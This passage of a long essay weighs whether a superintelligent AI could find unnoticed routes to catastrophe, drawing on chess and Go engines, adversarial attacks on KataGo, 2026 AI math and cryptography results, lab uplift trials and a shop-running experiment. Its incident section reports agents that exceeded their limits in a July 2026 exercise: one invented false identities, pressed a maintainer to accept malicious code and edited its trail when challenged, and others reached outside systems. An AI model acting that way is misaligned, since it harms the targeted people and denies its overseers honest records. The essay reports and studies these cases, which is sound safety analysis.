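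The table supports both of them. Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost 14–2 in blitz at knight odds, while Benjamin, aged 60 and with a rating of 2473, won the slow match. Benjamin won the first two games by keeping the position closed, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, describes. (In 1997 he had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its match with Garry Kasparov.)

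Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares fast and slow games at rook odds. In the slow games in Jerusalem, the engine scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that is a performance rating of 2321, 155 points above the players' average. Its performance rating in blitz against the top grandmasters was 2909. Having more time to think therefore helped the humans by about 600 points, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess. The Jerusalem players were mostly aged between 12 and 23 and probably better than their ratings, so the 600-point estimate may be too high.

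The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine breaks even with a player rated about 2600 if it gives up a knight, and about 2400 if it gives up a rook. The knight estimate is uncertain, because Benjamin's result alone would put the level near 2430, although the engine has improved since then. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the difference between blitz and a slow game matters more than the difference between a knight and a rook. An AI that could force people to decide quickly would need fewer resources to beat them.

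Even in a slow game with an extra rook, a human has little room for error. Every winner in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%. The engine kept positions complicated until a player overlooked something. One participant in the forum thread pointed out that an engine this far behind cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. Skill makes an opponent's mistakes more likely but doesn't change what would happen if both sides played perfectly, and people can reduce their mistakes by taking longer or using a computer.

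The organisers had to ban computer help because a player with an ordinary engine could find good moves without much skill. Barak and Edelman think we should picture a conflict with a scheming AI in the same way, with people using their own AI tools. That contest is much harder for the AI, as long as people can trust the tools.

With a large enough handicap, even a novice can beat a chess engine. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games, played against the engine when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter won on roughly the ninth attempt, after about 40 minutes of total play. With only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, the engine could create few threats, and its opponent could consider most of them.

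Attacking with even odds would also be a bad risk for an AI that people would shut down if it lost. If the Elo formula held at these handicaps, an engine that scored 50% against a 2400 player would need an opponent rated about 1600 to expect a score of 99% at the same handicap. An AI could therefore attack safely only at a much smaller handicap than the one at which it would win half the time.

### Whether people can understand the moves they missed

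In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still cite it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn such knowledge.

The researchers used AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without studying human games. They looked for patterns in its neural network that went with particular plans. They kept the patterns that carried information missing from human games and that a second AI could learn from examples, then chose chess positions to illustrate each one.

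Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below 2700. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions, then studied its choices and calculations, and finally tried a new set based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Moves found before | Moves found after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each test seems to have had 12 positions for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so their combined score would have risen from 13 out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but not strong evidence of learning, because the second set may have been easier and nobody took it without first seeing AlphaZero's solutions. On the other hand, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which Schut and colleagues attributed to overthinking.

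The players' comments are better evidence that they understood what they had missed. In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting a pawn to chase it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so that in one variation White could give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. The grandmaster hadn't seen the point of AlphaZero's move, but called it clever after reading the calculations.

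In Yudkowsky's terms, AlphaZero was cognitively uncontainable for these players, but these ideas weren't examples of strong uncontainability. However, Schut and colleagues chose ideas that looked teachable, and AlphaZero may have others that are harder to teach.

Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) describes how engines found defences in chess openings that experts had wrongly thought unplayable, and how leading players now use those defences. But these discoveries mostly helped the defending side, and the vast majority of games between top engines end in draws.

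A person can understand an idea and still carry it out less well than a machine. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how far the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another. This interdependence began to rise after 2008, as Go programs improved, and peaked in the years after AlphaGo's win. Today's professionals are close to some engines on this measure, but their error rate still climbs as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the engines' rate seems to stay low.

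### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position, but in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

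Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and trained a new attacker with 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

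KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet the attacker was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. The Elo formula can't describe this pattern because it gives each player a single rating. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker, so any ratings that fit these results would predict that the attacker loses to KataGo nearly every time.

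A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He overcame this handicap against a stronger player because he knew a trick that the bot had not learned to counter.

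KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker then stopped winning against the retrained version when it used a modest amount of search. After more training, however, the attacker used a slightly different form of the trick to win 47% of games against that same version, even when it had enough search to play at a superhuman level.

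Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three broader defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made positions, trained it against a succession of new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but none stopped new attackers trained to beat them. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that after nine rounds of training against successive attackers, KataGo still lost 42% of its games to the next one, even at a strongly superhuman level of search. The researchers also found new tricks, including one described in *Adversarial policies in Go* in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

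These results support part of the case for hidden routes, because they show that a simple winning method can go unnoticed in a game that experts study intensely. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. But the results weaken another part of the case, because the stronger player had missed the method. Being better overall doesn't protect an AI from such surprises, and people might find a simple way to defeat a system far more capable than they are.

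People trying to exploit a flaw in a superhuman AI would probably need a copy of it to practise on. The attackers who beat KataGo had a copy, and their trick kept working because KataGo couldn't learn from its mistakes during a game. An AI loose in the world might change its behaviour after the first successful attack. It would also have no copy of humanity to practise on, although Leela's training against imitations of people shows that a rough copy can be useful.

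### What the board leaves out

Both players in chess and Go know all the rules, and neither can change them. A winning plan can't depend on an undiscovered fact about how pieces move, so anyone who doubts a plan can test it by playing it out. The grandmasters' success at understanding AlphaZero is therefore poor evidence that people would understand a plan based on unknown physics. For the same reason, games can't test whether such plans exist.

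Game programs can also practice very easily. By June 2024, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, according to VnExpress, and each followed the same rules as a game against a grandmaster. An AI planning a catastrophe would have to rehearse it in a simulation that left out parts of the real world. Hidden information alone doesn't prevent a program from winning. Wang and colleagues mention one method that has beaten professionals at poker, where players can't see each other's cards, but a poker program knows what is in the deck and can deal itself as many practice hands as it needs.

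Both sides in a game also know when it has started. titotal thinks people could have an advantage much greater than an extra queen in chess if they caught a hostile AI early. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* objected that catching it would itself be a contest of intelligence, because a hostile AI would be unlikely to reveal itself when it was weakest.

Finally, chess players are given their pieces at the start, but an AI trying to cause human extinction might have to make its weapons, pay for them and hide them from inspectors until they were ready. When Leela lost to Xiong, its operators set up another challenge the same week, whereas people who had just defeated a hostile AI would have good reason not to let it try again.

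## What AI systems have already found that experts had missed

AI systems have done more than beat individual people at chess. In 2026, AI models settled questions that whole fields had worked on for decades. Most experts had probably been trying to prove the wrong answer to one of the best known of these questions.

### A false belief about points on a plane

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C, by choosing the grid's spacing carefully. That grows only slightly faster than n, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

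In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number that doesn't shrink. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. (With a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it eventually outgrows the extra factor that the grid provides.)

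OpenAI had given a general-purpose reasoning model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it disproved the unit distance conjecture without human help. Outside mathematicians then checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), several of them explain why people had missed it. Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in the field had considered the problem, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks most of them had tried to prove Erdős right. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worth extending his grid to other number systems, and know the right part of number theory. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent,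 one in 10,000 would meet all four.

The most natural way to replace Erdős's number system with another is also misleading. Sawin explains that it gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system you choose, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered this approach, but he found it "very scary" and made no progress.

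The mathematical tools for the disproof already existed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A list of k yes-or-no hints has 2^k possible versions, so someone without the hints could in principle try them all. That is 1,024 lists for 10 hints and about a trillion for 40. Gowers suspects that this disproof needs a fairly short list, and that a famous human proof of a related conjecture needed a much longer one.

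This is good evidence that a discovery can go unnoticed among published facts while many capable people look for it, but weaker evidence that AI can find things that need a long series of new ideas. Gowers doesn't expect that distinction to reassure people for long. He bets that AI will soon solve many problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line, and proving it became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

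In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed record of a failed attempt. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

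Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had reached. Its method combined recent papers with one from 2000. Subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had proved the result already, and proved it again from scratch. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then validated the work, and two outside experts examined the paper. Claude and a third Anthropic employee also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. The result doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all of these zeros lie on the line, and Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of it.

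Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a different method, in 17 million lines of Lean. An OpenAI model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one, in October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Human help mattered much more in Alpöge's proof than with Erdős's problem. His starting point was an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove an easier relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced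 me" near the end. The work took six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked both the proof and the statement within a day, using several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a wrong proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, as Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

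Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the surprise was how soon it was proved. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days earlier. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in 2035, and when somebody asked Claude for the chance of one within 40 days, it answered 0.05%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these predictions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

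According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford told reporters that no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians are still better off than Yudkowsky's 10th-century observer with the blueprint of an air conditioner, because they have software that verifies the proof. Nobody has software that can verify a plan to be carried out in the physical world, and an AI that made such a plan wouldn't have it either.

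### A real attack on codes that still hold

Cryptographers trust a code when many able people have attacked the mathematics behind it for years without finding a fast way to break it. Banks depend on this "noseeum" argument, which treats the failure to find a method as evidence that none exists. AI models weakened the argument twice in 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, according to The Hacker News (2026). At a billion steps a second, the time needed would drop from 585 years to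 under five minutes. The two larger versions also lost strength but remain impractical to attack. Claude took about 60 hours to develop and verify the HAWK attack. Neither the HAWK nor the AES result affects any system in use.

The November results concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that cryptographers had thought even quantum computers couldn't solve efficiently. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who read the work before its release, said it "seems to have been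 entirely discovered by prompting Claude", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*.

A new attack can be much faster than the old one on large enough problems and still be useless at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/10) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log2 n)^3).

| Size of problem (n) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
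|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^26 | 2^512 |
| 4,096 | 2^410 | 2^1,728 |
| 65,536 | 2^6,554 | 2^4,096 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^104,858 | 2^8,000 |

The new attack beats the old one only when n passes about 34,000. The real standards keep each structured block at size 256 and gain strength by using more blocks, so strengthening them this way doesn't bring them within the attack's reach. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains this in its account of the assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. The panel found that even 2^1000 quantum operations wouldn't come close to breaking the smallest versions of either standard. At these sizes, the new method needs far more computation than the best previously known attacks, which are themselves impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for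 Post-Quantum Migration*.

The discovery was real. *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (NPR, 2026) quotes one of the outside researchers who read it as saying that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". But using it to do harm would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and knowing the algorithm doesn't help anyone build one. The same batch of work also helped defenders. Anthropic said that three of its four papers increased its confidence in lattices without the extra structure, according to *'A complete nothingburger'* (The Block, 2026). Anthropic had also shown drafts to cryptographers and the US government before publishing, which a hostile discoverer wouldn't do.

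The review panel expects improvements to the attack soon, and the next result may be less harmless. IT-Administrator also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the work in certain searches must grow. These attacks take only slightly less than exponential time. Still, the argument that some searches are too large for any mind rests partly on conjectures like the one OpenAI disproved.

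On 2 December, three US agencies acknowledged that AI companies had made discoveries that bear on cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Scott Aaronson thinks it would take a miracle for all of today's cryptography to come through the advance of AI intact. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Both remarks are in AFP's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. (A melted internet would be a disaster, but it is a long way from extinction.)

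Even a large mathematical advance might not cause any damage. Knodel makes this point in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), using the question of whether P = NP, roughly whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. If P = NP, the damage would still depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems in practice. Cryptographers also expect some codes to be broken, so they design systems that let engineers replace one code with another. That preparation works even against attacks nobody has thought of, if engineers learn of them in time.

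### Old flaws in software and new viruses of bacteria

The software flaws that AI has found are closer to practical use. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave examples of flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic's models also found flaws in the Firefox browser, several of them severe, and Mozilla fixed them, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*.

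A researcher can often confirm such a flaw by running the program and watching it fail. Repairing it takes longer, because someone has to understand the report, write a fix and get users to install it. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic kept the details of the rest private, but an attacker with the same model would have had no reason to wait for the fixes. BISI's main concern is that finding flaws and turning them into attacks now costs less and depends less on scarce experts.

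Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute described the first working virus genomes written by an AI model in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025). The researchers started from a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium E. coli. They tested about 300 of the model's designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. All 16 infect E. coli, not people.

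Nobody had been looking for these viruses in particular, so it would be a stretch to say that experts had missed them. About 5% of the attempts succeeded. That rate is excellent when you can make 300 attempts and each failure takes only a little laboratory time, but a planner with a single attempt at those odds would have about a 95% chance of failing.

### How much depends on a quick check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be verified and on open-ended ones. Nearly everything AI found in these cases could be verified. A checker can test whether a proof is valid, and running a program can show whether a flaw crashes it. Testing the virus designs took longer but also gave a clear answer.

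An AI can succeed even if most of its ideas are bad, as long as it can test them quickly and accurately. Suppose that only one idea in 1,000 works. With a quick test that is never wrong, an AI that tries 3,000 ideas has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and it knows which one it is. Now suppose that the test passes every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. About 11 of every 1,000 ideas pass, and only one of those works, so an AI that acts on an idea that passed has about a 9% chance of success. If the test passes 10% of the bad ideas, the chance is about 1%.

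Someone planning a catastrophe would have only imperfect tests, such as simulations that leave things out. That is a serious handicap for a planner that relies on trying a great many ideas, as Claude did with the zeta function, but it matters much less for one whose ideas are better to begin with. If one idea in ten works, and a test passes every good idea and 1% of the bad ones, an idea that passes will work 92% of the time. We can't tell from the record in mathematics which kind of planner a superintelligence would be, because both kinds succeed when they have a perfect checker.

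In a reaction to the Riemann proof quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky said the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill doesn't reach far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. These views could both be right, because skill at testable work might not help directly with an open-ended plan but might still help to build a system that is good at such plans.

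Two cases are partial counterexamples to the pattern because they required judgement. Nobody can test in advance whether it is better to try to prove a famous conjecture or to disprove it, yet the model working on Erdős's problem spent most of its effort trying to disprove it. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read its reasoning, attributed this to some mixture of good intuition, a taste for constructions and willingness to try long shots. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude recognised that a by-product was worth writing up, although Sumner had asked for something else. But a bad judgement would have wasted only computing time, and the final answer could still be checked, so these cases don't show that AI would judge well where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can tell for years whether a choice was right.

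It is harder to say how often experts are wrong when they find nothing. Daniel Litt, writing with Alon and colleagues, points out that the best mathematics AI has produced on its own came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI. Nobody can turn that number into a success rate without knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

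Even so, the record weakens the sceptics' claim that there are no undiscovered routes to extinction. In geometry and lattice cryptography, AI found approaches that experts had missed despite having every reason to look. Erdős's problem also suggests that a long search can be weaker evidence than it seems if everyone searches in the same direction. Very few people have looked for ways to kill everybody, so their failure to find many is weak evidence that few exist.

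The successes in mathematics, cryptography and software needed no new facts about the physical world. The models combined published results or examined existing code. These successes support the idea that AI could find a hidden route if the necessary facts are already published, but they aren't evidence against Kelly's argument that some facts can come only from experiments. People did the experiments that the virus work required.

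These discoveries are also weak evidence about execution, since Claude had no opponent and its owner paid for the computers and encouraged it. No machine exists that can run the lattice attack. Finding software flaws comes closest to execution, because an attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw over the internet on the day it is discovered, without building anything physical.

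## Trials and incidents that test whether AI can carry out plans

Someone who wants to release a pathogen has to make it first, unlike someone exploiting a software flaw. An AI without a body would need people to do that work, at least at first. An uplift trial measures how much AI improves people's ability to do it by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't.

### Novices in a laboratory

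*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

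The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, chance alone would produce a lead that large about 15% of the time.

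The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and on one of them they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

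AI appears to help much more with written and computer-based work. Models were already outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such work as novices without it.

Part of the gap arose because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the laboratory tasks. But practical skill mattered too. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

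Even with a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, unlimited attempts and nobody trying to stop them, 94% of participants failed, which supports the sceptics. But a far more capable AI would presumably recommend the right materials, and it needn't rely on novices. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, says in the story Scripps News ran that people already ask AIs which laboratory experiments to do. He finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking one of these people into making and releasing a virus.

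The trial can't test whether people would notice that advice served a purpose other than the stated one, because its participants knew what they were trying to make. A trial that could test this would use experienced scientists and count how often they noticed.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. In a later reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that Anthropic keeps strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He gives no figures, so the reply doesn't show whether newer models help much more in the laboratory or only with written tasks.

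### Running a shop

Running a business for weeks tests different skills, such as noticing your own mistakes and dealing with people who want something from you. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

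The shop started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 a month later. Its worst loss came from metal cubes, which the model bought as a novelty and sold for less than it had paid. The model also once told customers it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. It directed payments to an account that didn't exist and gave discounts when customers pressed for them.

Later in 2025, Anthropic ran the shop again with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also added better record-keeping tools and a second AI as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The manager helped less, since it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Wall Street Journal journalists who tried a version in their newsroom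 talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages vending machines for a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about $3,800, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, with about $8,000. Andon Labs reckoned that a good strategy would make about $63,000. So the models were improving fast but were still well short of what a competent plan could earn. (Anthropic has released stronger models since.)

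The real shops were easy tests in some ways, since people did the physical work and the AI could lose money without being shut down. But customers enjoyed trying to trick it, and an AI dealing with suppliers and officials would have to expect that too. Procedures fixed many of the mistakes without a fundamentally different AI, so at least some of the early 2025 failures look more like inexperience than a lasting limit.

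### Attempts on real people and systems

In July 2026, AI agents went beyond a cybersecurity exercise and acted against real people or organisations that had not agreed to be part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running the exercise on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

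In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Nobody had told any of them to deceive people. They were trying to solve the exercise, which a faulty prompt had sometimes made look impossible.

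The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But AISI says that in several cases the activity nearly succeeded, and that alert people rather than any technical barrier stopped it.

At first, AISI couldn't rule out that the agent was treating the attack as part of the game. But when AISI replayed the scenario in October, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make the model attack less often.

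Anthropic also disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

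Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only in August because its first search missed the records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had submitted real forms when it should only have practised, run commands on a university's server, and accessed public data that normally costs money. Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian account of the report.

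In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system flagged as spam. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

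The operators varied widely in how quickly they noticed. AISI took at most three days, while Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and about seven months to find the January incident. Within an hour of the alert, AISI's agents had lost any chance to retry, but an AI that went unnoticed for months could have tried many things. No one has reported that these agents hid from their operators, so an AI that did hide might go unnoticed for longer. However, AISI is adding real-time monitoring of its tests, and Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

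Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that critics should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. These incidents fit that argument quite well, since human attackers use false identities and badly protected servers all the time, and ordinary caution defeated the worst attempt. None of the agents used a hidden route. But they showed that AI can already pursue a plan of several steps against real people, change tactics when it meets resistance, and pass useful things on to other agents.

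### The case of molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, or building machines almost atom by atom, is probably the most commonly proposed hidden route. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that uses made-to-order biological parts and an unwitting human helper to produce a first generation of microscopic machines. Those machines build better ones from a diamond-like material. The better ones copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because a superintelligence would presumably think of something better.

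Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" example is useful because a sceptic can investigate it, as titotal did in a 2023 forum post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* The phrase turned out to be Yudkowsky's own, not a term from the scientific literature. The nearest real research concerned diamond mechanosynthesis, in which a very fine tip would place carbon atoms a few at a time.

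A handful of theorists had designed tools and simulated the reactions. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had argued publicly against parts of Drexler's vision, won a grant to test the idea in a laboratory, and his team managed to flip pairs of silicon atoms on a surface. titotal found no sign that anyone had built even a simple diamond structure this way, let alone a machine that copies itself, and doubted that an AI could succeed without extensive experiments. Simulation could replace only some of that work, because the computation needed for accurate quantum calculations grows quickly with the number of atoms.

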